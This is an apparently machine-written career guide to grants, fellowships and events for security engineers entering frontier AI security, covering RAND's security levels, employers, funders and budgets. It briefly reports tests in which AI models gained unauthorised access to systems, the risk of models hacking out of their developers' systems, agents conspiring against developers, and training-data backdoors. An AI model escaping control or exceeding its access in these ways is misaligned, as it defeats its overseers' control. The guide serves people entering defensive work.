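# Fellowships, career grants and community events for security professionals entering AI security

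## What frontier AI security jobs are and where outside support fits

Frontier AI security is a young branch of information security that protects the most capable AI models, and the systems that train and run them, from theft, sabotage and unauthorised use. The companies that build these models hire for it directly, as do some governments, specialist firms and non-profits. There is also a small set of grants, fellowships, bootcamps, conference events and informal communities meant to bring more security professionals into the field. Much of the money for these efforts comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

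A security professional considering a move into AI security needs to know which kind of support, if any, would help. A funder needs to know whether the people who found jobs after receiving support would have found them anyway, which is harder to determine. Both questions depend on what the jobs are.

### What a security team protects, and from whom

The most valuable single asset is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, published a long report on their theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Estimates at the time put the cost of training at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the cost of running a stolen copy at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).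 Those prices are out of date, but a thief still avoids the cost of training.

Research secrets are harder to guard than model weights. To steal weights, a thief has to move terabytes of data undetected, but an engineer can simply memorize a model's architecture. RAND has since extended its framework to these secrets, which it calls algorithmic insights and which are found in code, documents, messages and people's heads.

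Another part of the work is securing the infrastructure used to train and serve models. An intruder can do damage there without stealing anything, for instance by tampering with training data so that the finished model misbehaves in response to a hidden cue. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore defines security in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models.

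The possible attackers include criminals, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and foreign intelligence services. By 2026 they also included the AI models themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Besides theft, it names the risks that Anthropic's own models might hack their way out of the company's systems and that outsiders might use AI models to break in.

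### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials. The researchers listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and the experts estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker on a scale of 1 to 5. Each security level is the protection a system needs against one of those classes, and a defensive measure generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it counters.

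| Level | Attackers a system should be able to stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Storage of weights on servers only, mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme |
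| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

For a job-seeker, the most telling entries in RAND's full lists are the staffing requirements, which call for experience that a short course cannot provide. At SL3, the security team needs experience of advanced persistent threats, meaning well-resourced intruders who may stay inside a network for years. At SL4, it also needs people who can discover unknown software vulnerabilities, and testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies.

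The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered the levels as a rough calibration and said it did not intend them as a compliance standard. It also judged SL5 unachievable at the time.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted controls for that top level for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Their design relies on a network with no outside connection. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation reduces productivity, and planned to run some of its inference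 systems (which produce a model's answers) in isolation soon. Security engineers can therefore expect at least some paid work on designs that RAND considered out of reach two years earlier.

### Three kinds of work called "AI security"

Recruiters, course providers and conference organisers use "AI security" for at least three jobs. The first, frontier AI security, is protecting the models of a few developers. The second, AI for cyber defence, is using AI models to find and fix weaknesses in other software, such as the code that runs a power grid. The third is securing the AI applications of ordinary companies. For example, a bank that adds a chatbot has to stop customers from using it to get other people's data.

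NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide in December 2025 that covers the second and third of these. It advises organisations on securing the AI systems they adopt, using AI in their defences and withstanding attackers who use AI. Protecting a frontier model's weights from a foreign intelligence service is not one of its focus areas. The techniques also overlap less than the shared name suggests. RAND left most prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text a model will read) off its list of attacks because it is seldom part of weight theft, but anyone securing a company chatbot has to worry about it a good deal.

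The titles of programmes and sessions are a poor guide to which job they concern. The AI Security Forum brought about 200 people together in Las Vegas in August 2025, alongside the hacker conference DEF CON, and one of its tracks was called "AI for defensive security". A Cisco vice-president spoke in that track about AI models for cybersecurity, as the name suggests, but Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, spoke about AI agents that might conspire against their own developers, which is a frontier AI security problem. Several other sessions covered measuring how well AI models can hack. This related specialism doesn't protect models by itself, but some of the same employers hire for it. Before applying to a programme, readers may want to ask what its graduates could protect, and against whom.

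### Who employs people

AI developers hire security engineers much as other large technology companies do. Anthropic's undated advertisement for a *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* lists duties that include managing credentials across several cloud providers, hardening the pipeline that builds and releases software, and designing systems that guard weights and training data. Anthropic has also sought an operating-systems specialist to harden its infrastructure down to the kernel, and a programme manager to keep such projects on schedule. All three jobs exist in conventional security, though the asset they protect here is unusual.

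Governments also hire security staff. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and needs to protect its own systems. The institute's full-time *Staff/Principal Security Engineer, Trust & Risk* in London builds and runs its security risk platforms.

Specialist firms sell research and testing to AI developers. Irregular (2025), formerly Pattern Labs, announced $80 million of funding in September 2025 and named OpenAI and Anthropic among its partners. The firm co-wrote the RAND report, and its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes work with the UK government on evaluating models' hacking abilities. Irregular's *Cyber Researcher* describes a job that combines protecting model weights with testing whether an AI can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities. Applicants need a strong background in security research, which could include finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware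 or competing in capture-the-flag contests (hacking competitions with planted targets). The heads of two smaller firms spoke at the AI Security Forum, Attestable's on cryptographic proofs that a computation ran as claimed and Ulyssean's on how attackers could get into giant data centres.

Think tanks and research organisations make up the rest. RAND employs researchers on the subject, some of them as fellows. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, offers $214,000 to $280,000 in San Francisco, or £144,000 to £189,000 in London, for an AI Security Researcher to find and fix both conventional threats and threats from AI agents. Anthropic offers $405,000 to $485,000 for its senior engineering post. The two jobs differ in seniority and content, so the pay gap is weak evidence about employers in general, but both figures matter to anyone considering giving up a salary for a living allowance.

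### Demand in 2026

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort began in early April, after the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work. Anthropic halted most new product features for the effort, which strongly suggests that the work was urgent. This is weaker evidence of openings for outsiders, because Anthropic used existing employees and not all of them were assigned to security.

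Anthropic (2026) was still recruiting for its security engineering team in a listing dated 10 September, well after most of the redirected teams had finished. On 19 October, it added the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying computing platform to a hardening plan with a target date of 1 July 2027, because it was building its own data centres. That should widen the range of useful backgrounds to include experience in building security, guarding and firmware. This evidence comes from a single company and does not show how many vacancies there are.

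### The steps of a move

Moving from conventional security into this field usually involves five steps, though people skip some and take others out of order. Each kind of outside support helps with some steps more than others. A career-transition grant funds people while they study, explore or do unpaid work during a career change, but it doesn't come with a job. A fellowship selects people to do a project under a mentor for a fixed term, usually with a stipend for living costs. A bootcamp is an intensive course lasting days or weeks.

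| Step | What the person does | Support that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what differs | Studies how developers train and serve models, and who might attack them | Bootcamps, courses, informal communities |
| Test one's fit | Tries the work before committing to it | Short courses, fellowships, grants |
| Produce visible work | Publishes research or a tool that an employer can judge | Fellowships for supervision, grants for time |
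| Meet employers | Talks to people who do the work and who hire | Conference events, communities, fellowship mentors |
| Get hired | Applies and goes through interviews | Job boards and referrals; the employer decides |

Entering AI security is easier for a security professional than the field's reputation suggests. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact, describes the work in its career review *AI security* as still close to conventional information security. It favours people who already have security skills because it considers knowledge of AI much easier to add.

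Experienced security engineers still have specific things to learn. An engineer may have relied for years on confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data private from the machine that processes it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips this protection depends partly on the host's main processor, and that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. Both gaps are serious when the attacker is a state with physical access to the hardware. The group's draft also limits the bandwidth out of the enclosures that hold the model weights, so that a thief who gets past every other defence still cannot extract the weights quickly. This limit may rule out training one model across several distant sites, and a newcomer needs to understand how training works to see why researchers would object.

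Grants and fellowships can help most with testing one's fit and producing visible work, which take more time than most full-time jobs leave free. Visible work may also help in interviews. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for candidates, lists a coding test, a system-design exercise, the presentation of a technical project, two days of remote interviews and reference checks, though the guide deserves some caution because it is hosted outside the company's own web domain. Candidates could present a fellowship project, or one from their current job if their employer lets them talk about it.

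Many people get these jobs without outside support. For its senior post, Anthropic asks for at least eight years of software engineering with deep security expertise, and a command of cryptography and identity systems. It wants enthusiasm for AI safety but does not require experience with AI, and it accepts applications at any time. An engineer who meets these requirements loses little by applying first and looking at grants and fellowships if rejected.

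## Grants that pay for a career change

Two funders, Coefficient Giving and BlueDot Impact, offer open career-transition grants that a security professional could use. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large philanthropic funder with roots in effective altruism. BlueDot Impact is a British organisation that also runs courses on AI safety. Neither has a programme specifically for security. Both want to reduce global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm on a worldwide scale, so applicants have to explain how protecting AI models would reduce those risks.

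### What the grants cover

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* has the wider scope, covering graduate degrees, unpaid internships, independent study, online courses, professional certifications and periods of exploration for people at any career stage and in any country. One of its nine hypothetical applicants is a software engineer who spends three months studying for information security certifications and hopes eventually to work for an organisation that reduces catastrophic risk.

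That example fits a programmer entering security better than someone already in the field. An engineer with ten years in security gains little from another general certificate, because they usually lack knowledge of how developers train and serve models. Two of the other hypothetical applicants are closer to that engineer's situation. One is a former senior machine-learning engineer who takes six months to study AI risk and investigate careers in reducing it. The other is an experienced management consultant who takes three months to look for new uses for existing skills and apply for jobs.

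BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* pay $20,000 to $200,000 for a fixed period of full-time work on a move into AI safety or biosecurity. Recipients may not hold another job, even part-time. They also get advice, contact with other people making the same kind of move, and introductions where BlueDot can make useful ones. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* pay up to $20,000 for costs including the applicant's time, living expenses, computing, tools and conference travel. They don't require full-time work, so an engineer can use one for evening and weekend work.

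| | Coefficient Giving | BlueDot Career Transition Grant | BlueDot Rapid Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | No stated range | $20,000 to $200,000 | Up to $20,000 |
| Keeping a job | Not ruled out | Ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Application | Two texts of up to 250 words each, budget, CV, transcript | About 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Time to a decision | Six weeks (target) | About two weeks | About five days |
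| Degrees | Yes | Rarely | Not addressed |
| Where recipients can be | Any country | 23 countries and territories excluded | Same exclusions |

BlueDot says it cannot send money to the excluded countries, which include India, China and Russia. This suggests that the recipient's location and bank account matter more than nationality. An Indian engineer living in London may therefore be eligible, but would need to confirm this with BlueDot.

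### From application to final report

An application to Coefficient Giving includes a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget of up to half a page and a CV of up to two pages. The candidate has to explain how the proposed activity would lead to a career and how that career would reduce catastrophic risk. Coefficient accepts that plans may change or fail, but wants evidence that the candidate has thought about both steps critically and in reasonable detail. It sometimes consults outside advisers or holds a brief video interview, and it can decide faster for candidates who explain why they need a quick decision.

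BlueDot Impact asks for more evidence. Applicants supply examples of recent work, links to their best samples, milestones, a simple budget and a theory of change (an account of how the work would reduce the risk). Staff first check whether another BlueDot grant would suit the request better. They may then read a work sample, ask a follow-up question or call a reference, and they interview selected applicants. If they approve the grant, they agree the amount, duration and milestones with the recipient before paying. An engineer should therefore not resign just because an interview went well. Engineers with long notice periods have even more reason to agree a start date before resigning.

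Recipients of a Career Transition Grant send brief weekly updates on what they produced, what they learned and how their plans have changed. They also talk regularly with a contact at BlueDot about whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. At the end they write a short report, and BlueDot may ask for a follow-up. A person who takes a full-time job partway through returns the remaining money.

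Coefficient's stated conditions are lighter. Recipients must report any other income or funding they receive during the grant period, and Coefficient may then change the grant's amount or length. BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants are simpler still. BlueDot pays a single lump sum, which transfer and exchange fees may reduce, and expects a short report within 60 days of the end of the work. Recipients need written approval for any material change of plan.

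In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would assess applications jointly with BlueDot for "the next several weeks" while keeping the final decision. The notice was still up on 2 July. BlueDot's grant pages did not mention a joint review in November, but it is unclear whether the arrangement still holds. It may have ended, or BlueDot may not have seen a reason to advertise it. Anyone applying to both funders can ask Coefficient, and would be wise to assume that the same people might read both applications.

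### How the two funders judge need

Coefficient wants its money to make a difference, so it looks for candidates who cannot otherwise find enough funding or whose existing funding restricts what they can do. It may turn down promising people who have secured equivalent support elsewhere. It is particularly interested in people who have engaged deeply with questions about catastrophic risk or the long-term future.

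BlueDot Impact considers whether a grant would make the move more likely or improve its timing, focus, ambition or quality. Applicants can qualify even if they could make the move without the money. They also do not need a conventional background in AI safety. Strong work in a comparable field can count as evidence, which helps a security engineer who has published vulnerability research but read little about catastrophic risk.

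A well-paid engineer will probably find BlueDot's test easier to meet than Coefficient's. Many could live on savings for six months, and Coefficient does not say whether it counts savings as funding. The same engineer could truthfully tell BlueDot that a grant would bring their career change forward by a year.

The difference also matters when judging the programmes. If a grant brings an engineer into the field a year earlier than they would have come anyway, the extra year of work may be worth the money. But the grant has not produced an additional placement, meaning a job in the field that the person would never have taken without the programme. BlueDot's test is designed to admit such cases. Coefficient's test should exclude some of them, though it depends on what applicants disclose about their alternatives.

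### How much BlueDot has paid

In November 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Grants* listed $5.3 million awarded across 84 Career Transition Grants, an average of about $63,000. It also listed $4.3 million across 1,359 Rapid Grants, an average of about $3,200. Both totals include biosecurity grants, and BlueDot does not split them by profession, so they don't show how many security engineers received money.

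The averages still help set expectations. A typical Career Transition Grant is probably much nearer the bottom of the range than the top, though a few very large awards can pull an average up and BlueDot gives no median. The low average for Rapid Grants partly reflects older, tighter limits. When BlueDot Impact published *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* early in the programme, it had only just raised the maximum to $10,000. It then looked for concrete work already in progress and a specific cost that was holding the work back. It now also accepts requests for time to explore or to begin something new.

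Applicants for BlueDot's smaller Rapid Grants, worth a few thousand dollars, don't need to have taken one of its courses. However, BlueDot's participants, alumni and facilitators are more likely to receive a grant, as are active members of the wider AI safety and biosecurity communities. A security professional without these ties may therefore need a stronger case.

### The Long-Term Future Fund has closed

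Older advice for people changing careers often mentions the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants from 2017 as part of EA Funds, a grantmaking project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to the fund's *Closing the LTFF*, its managers decided in 2026 to step down and close it because they thought they had more valuable things to do with their time, and because other grantmakers had by then set up large programmes, including some for career transitions. Unusual grants, including some to individuals, had also taken up a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk for the parent charity.

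The fund paid small amounts for security training. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists its grants from January 2022 to April 2023. One person received $8,589 for SEC401, a course from the training company SANS, and another received $5,550 to attend the hacker conferences DEF CON and Black Hat. A third received $2,000 for the OSCP, a certification in penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission). These grants total $16,139, out of $12.16 million paid in the period. The three recipients were anonymous, and the entries do not record whether they intended to protect AI models. The fund may have made other grants for security training, since 52 recipients asked it not to publish reports on their grants.

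A much larger security grant, of $98,000, went to Jeffrey Ladish to start Palisade Research, which demonstrates the hacking abilities of AI models. The money covered six months of his living costs and the new organisation's expenses. Ladish already knew the field, having worked on information security at Anthropic among other places, and he was founding an organisation, so his grant is a poor guide to what a newcomer could have obtained.

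An applicant's chances can also depend heavily on the funder's finances. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications in the period to April 2023, counting those it rejected without a full review. In the following eleven months, it accepted 19.3%, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report. The fund had raised its standard several times as money became scarce, then relaxed it when donations recovered.

EA Funds has launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million to start. Individuals can apply at any time, and grants will typically be below $150,000. But the fund concentrates on early-stage projects, because EA Funds believes the field already has many ways to develop people and too few new organisations. It therefore suits an engineer who wants to start a security company or non-profit better than one who wants six months to study.

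The old fund's former managers will oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of its remaining money, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a shared platform where evaluators rank projects and donors choose whose rankings to follow. The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with later rounds about every three months. Long-Term Future Fund managers transferred nearly all pending applications to the platform if the applicants had agreed. Individuals are eligible, though the managers describe the platform mainly as funding for ambitious early-stage projects.

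### Money for a project

Some security grants pay for a specific project rather than a career change. The funder judges what the applicant will build or discover. Such a grant can still support someone between jobs if the budget includes their time, but they need a well-defined project before they apply.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* asks for a proposal of up to 3,000 words on a problem involving both AI and security. Applicants can request a full research grant or only credits for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI wants the results shared for the greatest public benefit and excludes offensive security projects. It does not promise a reply, having received thousands of applications in earlier rounds. *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's website, describes a $1 million initiative with grants starting at $10,000, but that text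 is labeled as AI-written, so the amounts need checking.

Most of this is AI for cyber defence. An applicant might win a grant for a tool that sorts security alerts with a language model and learn nothing about guarding model weights. They would still have a public piece of work, and possibly contacts at a company that hires security engineers. Applicants also have to accept that OpenAI may independently develop or fund similar or identical ideas.

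The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, has run a call closer to frontier AI security. Its *Request for Proposals* covers automated searches for vulnerabilities, software whose security can be mathematically proved, and isolated computing environments. Grants typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000, individuals can apply, and the institute aims to decide within eight weeks of each quarterly deadline. Earlier grants include one for formal threat models and another for training professionals through simulated attacks. In October 2025, however, the institute noted in the call that the programme's focus was shifting and that it would fund only a few exceptional projects that round. The call may since have closed, so applicants may want to confirm that it is open before writing a proposal.

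### A worked budget for six months

Suppose a mid-career security engineer in the United States earns $180,000 a year and wants to spend six months on a project about protecting model weights. Living costs are $6,000 a month, and private health insurance costs another $900. The engineer sets aside 25% of any grant for tax and expects to spend three months looking for a job after the grant ends. These figures are invented, and readers will need to substitute their own, especially for the tax rate. BlueDot describes its Career Transition Grant as a fellowship grant, separate from any employment or contract for services, and advises recipients to consult a tax adviser in their own country.

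The Long-Term Future Fund's old rule of thumb is a starting point for the amount. The fund commonly offered about 70% of what the recipient would earn for similar work in industry, according to Bergal and colleagues. If such work pays the engineer's present salary, the grant would be $63,000 for six months. This matches BlueDot's average grant, although BlueDot has not published how long its grants last.

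| | Full-time grant | Small grant for evening work |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $63,000 | $5,000 |
| Salary forgone during the six months, before tax | $90,000 | $0 |
| Set aside for tax | $15,750 | $1,250 |
| Private health insurance | $5,400 | $0 (employer's plan continues) |
| Living costs | $36,000 | $0 (salary covers them) |
| Computing and conference travel | $3,750 | $3,750 |
| Left at the end | $2,100 | $0 |
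| Runway: three months of living costs and insurance | $20,700 | $0 |
| Savings needed | $18,600 | $0 |
| Hours of work | About 1,040 | About 208 |

A full-time grant covers the engineer's bills for six months but not during the job search that follows. The engineer also loses more income than the savings line shows. Someone who starts a job at the old salary the day the grant ends has given up $27,000 before tax, and someone who needs three more months has given up $72,000. Lost employer pension contributions and company shares would add to both figures.

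A larger request can close the gap. Oliver Habryka, one of the old fund's managers, thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. For this engineer, that would mean $75,600 to $88,200, and the top figure is barely enough to cover the three months of job-hunting. It may be safer to include the job search in the grant period and say so in the plan, as Coefficient's hypothetical consultant does. Under BlueDot's terms, the engineer could not count on keeping a surplus. Someone who spent a $63,000 grant evenly and was hired after four months would return about $21,000.

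With the evening grant, the engineer keeps their salary but has only eight hours a week for the work instead of forty. That is enough to learn how model-serving systems work or to write a small tool, but probably not enough for a serious research project. The engineer also needs to check whether their employment contract allows outside work and who would own the results. Unpaid leave could combine some advantages of both options, because the engineer could return to the old job afterward. Coefficient's hypothetical applicants include a professor on a one-year sabbatical. BlueDot doesn't explain whether a job on hold breaks its full-time rule.

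A funder could instead spend $63,000 on twelve of the small grants, which would pay for about 2,500 hours of evening work rather than 1,040 full-time hours. Some of those twelve people would have done the work unpaid, and some will discover that they dislike the field, which is better to learn before they resign than after.

It makes sense for most engineers to start with a small grant. Working in the evenings lets them find out whether they enjoy the subject before they give up a salary. It also produces the recent evidence that BlueDot wants from anyone asking for a full-time grant. Engineers who already have such evidence, and whose next project needs long stretches of uninterrupted time, can apply directly for a full-time grant.

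### Why applications fail

BlueDot Impact wants to see concrete recent action and is likely to refuse applicants who show only an intention to enter the field. Security professionals may find this hard to show because their best work is often confidential. An engineer who spent three years keeping intruders out of a bank's systems may have nothing to link to. BlueDot will consider an explanation of comparable evidence and may contact a reference, but an applicant would make the case more easily with a published analysis of one AI developer's security commitments, written over a few weekends.

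Another weakness is failing to explain how the work would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. "AI systems need better security" is also true of a bank's chatbot, where a leak of customer records would not be a global catastrophe. A stronger application explains each step from the work to the catastrophe it would help prevent. For example, the engineer plans to build a narrower interface between staff and model weights, so that one bribed employee cannot copy the weights and a hostile state therefore cannot run the model with its safeguards removed. The applicant should also explain why six months of funded work would put them in a position to build that interface, since Coefficient looks for both explanations.

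Funders differ widely on whether they will pay for a degree. BlueDot generally won't fund a master's or a doctorate because it considers them an indirect route for most people, though it makes exceptions. Coefficient funds both. The Long-Term Future Fund was in between. In 2023 it gave a Stanford student $40,680 towards a master's in computer science, although its managers were somewhat unsure about funding such degrees, according to Zhang and colleagues. Coefficient is therefore the better choice for a security engineer who wants a degree, and a good application would explain what the degree adds to their experience.

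A job is sometimes better than a grant. Bergal and colleagues describe a researcher who asked the Long-Term Future Fund for money to study the inner workings of AI models. The grant manager encouraged him to apply to AI safety organisations, because people tend to get more done there. The fund still gave him $50,000, reasoning that those jobs were competitive and he would probably not get one. A senior security engineer may find it harder to argue that they are unlikely to be hired, since AI developers hire directly for skills such engineers already have. Evidence of an unsuccessful job application, with some idea of what the applicant lacked, would show a funder what the grant is for.

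Funders also reject good applications. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* presents fictionalised versions of requests that the fund's managers narrowly accepted or rejected. It tells donors that more money would let the fund support projects of similar or slightly lower quality. A rejection from a funder in that position may mean only that the applicant ranked just below the point where the money ran out, so it is worth trying another funder or applying again with newer work.

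## Research fellowships open to security professionals

A fellowship provides a mentor and usually a choice of projects, whereas grant applicants have to find both themselves. At least five fellowships that recruited between December 2025 and October 2026 accept security professionals. The Heron AI Security Fellowship is the only one specifically for people with security experience. The Heron AI Security Initiative offers it with Apart Research, an AI safety organisation that also runs the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship. Anthropic, OpenAI and MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, each run a fellowship that admits people from many backgrounds.

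| Fellowship | Length and hours | Pay | Latest deadline | Closest kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 4 months, 8 to 30 hours a week | $1,000 to $2,000 per milestone | 3 January 2026 | Frontier AI security |
| Secure Program Synthesis | At least 8 hours a week | None by default | 31 May 2026 | AI for cyber defence |
| Anthropic, AI Security | 4 months, 40 hours a week | $3,850 a week | 18 October 2026 | Mostly AI for cyber defence |
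| MATS, Systems Security | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, housing and meals | 6 September 2026 | Frontier AI security |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend, amount not announced | 3 May 2026 | General AI safety research |

Anthropic accepts applications continuously and MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so missing a deadline for either delays an applicant by a few months. OpenAI called its fellowship a pilot, which makes a second round less certain.

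### Part-time fellowships at Apart Research

Heron fellows work in small teams, with expert advisers, on projects that combine cybersecurity and frontier AI. They work remotely or from shared offices in London, Tel Aviv and San Francisco. Each team aims to produce a publishable paper, an open-source prototype or a technical report. Applicants need a strong background in security or cryptography but don't need experience with AI.

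A second listing for the same programme, *AI Security Fellowship*, lists projects in AI infrastructure security, adversarial model security and technical AI governance. The infrastructure projects are frontier AI security work. Adversarial projects usually involve tricking a model into misbehaving, which may matter as much to a bank with a chatbot as to an AI developer, so applicants can only tell from the individual project whether it is also frontier work.

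Apart Research's application form has candidates rank three projects, explain why the work interests them and describe their main specialty. Apart also asks for a work sample, but tells people who cannot share one not to worry. Candidates must say how many hours they can work each week and when, because the organisers want teammates whose hours overlap.

Heron pays fellows in stages as they reach milestones, and also covers conference travel and gives prizes for the best papers. The total depends on the number of stages, which the listings don't specify. A fellow who completed three stages, for example, would receive $3,000 to $6,000. Both listings carry a notice that AI wrote the text, so anyone applying to a later round should confirm the hours and pay.

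Apart Research's Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship, run with Atlas Computing, is about generating software automatically from a description of what it should do. As AI makes code easier to write, the hard part becomes stating exactly what the code must do and checking that the statement is right. Formal methods can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. But if a payroll system's specification omits who may change a bank account number, a program proven to meet it could still let a thief redirect someone's salary.

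Fellows work in small teams on problems of this kind, under mentors who propose the projects. Apart requires no particular background. It pays no stipend by default, but applicants who need one to take part can say so on the form. The work is closest to AI for cyber defence because the methods would apply to any important software, although an AI developer could also use them on the code that protects its weights.

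Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, a profile of Apart Research's chief executive, describes a full-time, in-person fellowship of six to eight weeks in 2026 on security-relevant AI safety projects, with mentors who advise remotely. Apart also offers to run programmes for organisations that want to explore a research direction and find talent without setting up a fellowship themselves. Applicants may want to ask which organisation is behind a project, since it may be looking to hire.

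### Anthropic's AI Security fellowship

Anthropic pays its AI Security fellows $3,850 a week in the United States, £2,310 in the UK or C$4,300 in Canada, plus benefits that vary by country. It expects them to work 40 hours a week for four months, with a possible extension. The US stipend comes to $65,450 over 17 weeks. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) gives a similar estimate of a little more than $65,000. A copy of Anthropic's listing on the job board of General Catalyst, an investment firm, wrongly labels the $3,850 as monthly pay.

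Each fellow also has about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows can work from shared offices in Berkeley or London, or remotely within the three countries. Anthropic wants fellows to finish with a public output, such as a paper submitted to a conference.

Candidates must be fluent in Python. For the security track, Anthropic looks favourably on penetration testing, vulnerability research, bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and published vulnerability reports. Experience with machine-learning research also helps, but it is not required, nor is a doctorate or published papers, according to Anthropic's call for the January 2027 cohort. Selection begins with an application and a reference check, followed by technical assessments, interviews and a discussion of research. Constellation, which runs the Berkeley workspace, manages the process.

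Experienced engineers will be competing with much younger applicants. USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, advertised the programme in September 2026 as a good opportunity for recent or soon-to-be graduates. A decade in security helps with the technical assessments, but someone who hasn't written much Python lately may need to practise first.

Anthropic's security projects mostly concern AI for cyber defence. In its listing for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, the company sought people to speed up "defensive use of AI to secure code and infrastructure". The later listing omitted that sentence but named the same five potential mentors. Fellows mainly use open-source models and publicly available interfaces, so they don't gain experience defending Anthropic's own systems.

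The choice of mentor could change this somewhat. One of the five mentors, Keri Warr, is technical lead of the team that secures Anthropic's infrastructure. Mentors pitch projects and fellows choose among them, so a fellow who wants to work on protecting model weights should raise it during matching. Applicants should also state which workstream they want, because by default Anthropic considers everyone for all five, including one on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does well) and one on the performance of machine-learning systems.

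### MATS and its security streams

MATS resembles a graduate research group more than a job. Fellows join a stream, a set of projects under one mentor or a small team, and a research manager helps them plan the work and remove obstacles. According to MATS, the Autumn 2026 fellowship ran for ten weeks from 28 September and offered $5,000 a month. The following round lasts twelve weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, and pays $6,400 a month, with up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical tracks, according to MATS's Winter 2027 call.

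Both rounds include housing, meals and travel. MATS's home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, lists a stipend of $1,250 a week, or about $5,400 a month. Applicants should confirm the rate for their cohort. Fellows can apply to extend their research for another six to twelve months with funding, and MATS says more than 80% of fellows receive an extension. For an engineer with a mortgage, the extension may matter more than the first twelve weeks, because it makes the fellowship closer to a year's contract than a short break from work.

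Both calls list cybersecurity among the desired backgrounds, but in a sentence addressed to policy professionals. The Systems Security track is a better match for hands-on engineers. MATS describes it as work on protecting the systems that run advanced AI, including data centres, hardware supply chains and model weights, and explicitly separates it from work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). MATS wants applicants with depth in at least one relevant area, such as cryptography, operating systems, hardware security or vulnerability research. Past fellows came from backgrounds including company security teams, chip design and government security work. Machine learning experience is welcome but optional.

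The general application takes one or two hours. Applicants who reach the second stage apply to individual streams and complete an evaluation for the track. After a central review, some streams set further tests before the final interviews. The track's outputs include security audits, technical specifications, prototype defences and demonstrations of attacks.

Individual mentors can set much stricter requirements than the track as a whole. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* describes a stream for future leaders of projects or organisations. Thiergart's group is building a prototype data centre meant to reach RAND's top security level. Fellows may visit it to test its physical components, measure how much an isolated network slows researchers down, or study where to buy trustworthy hardware. Applicants need at least three years of security or infrastructure engineering,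 or related experience, and must have led a novel project with at least two people. The mentors discourage anyone who needs heavily structured guidance or would refuse to work in the San Francisco Bay Area afterwards from applying.

Warr also mentors at MATS, where the work is closer to protecting a frontier developer. MATS's *Keri Warr* covers methods for reaching RAND's security levels SL4 and SL5, including preventing the theft of model weights, securing training clusters and using AI to detect insider threats. Applicants must have some experience in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. A security engineer could probably meet the machine learning requirement by spending a few weekends training small models before applying.

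Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, is recruiting people for his MATS stream to break into real AI deployments and show companies that their systems are insecure. He invites anyone with several years in cybersecurity to write to him directly, an unusual offer that is worth taking up. His stream is in the Systems Security track, though it concerns deployed applications more than weights or data centres.

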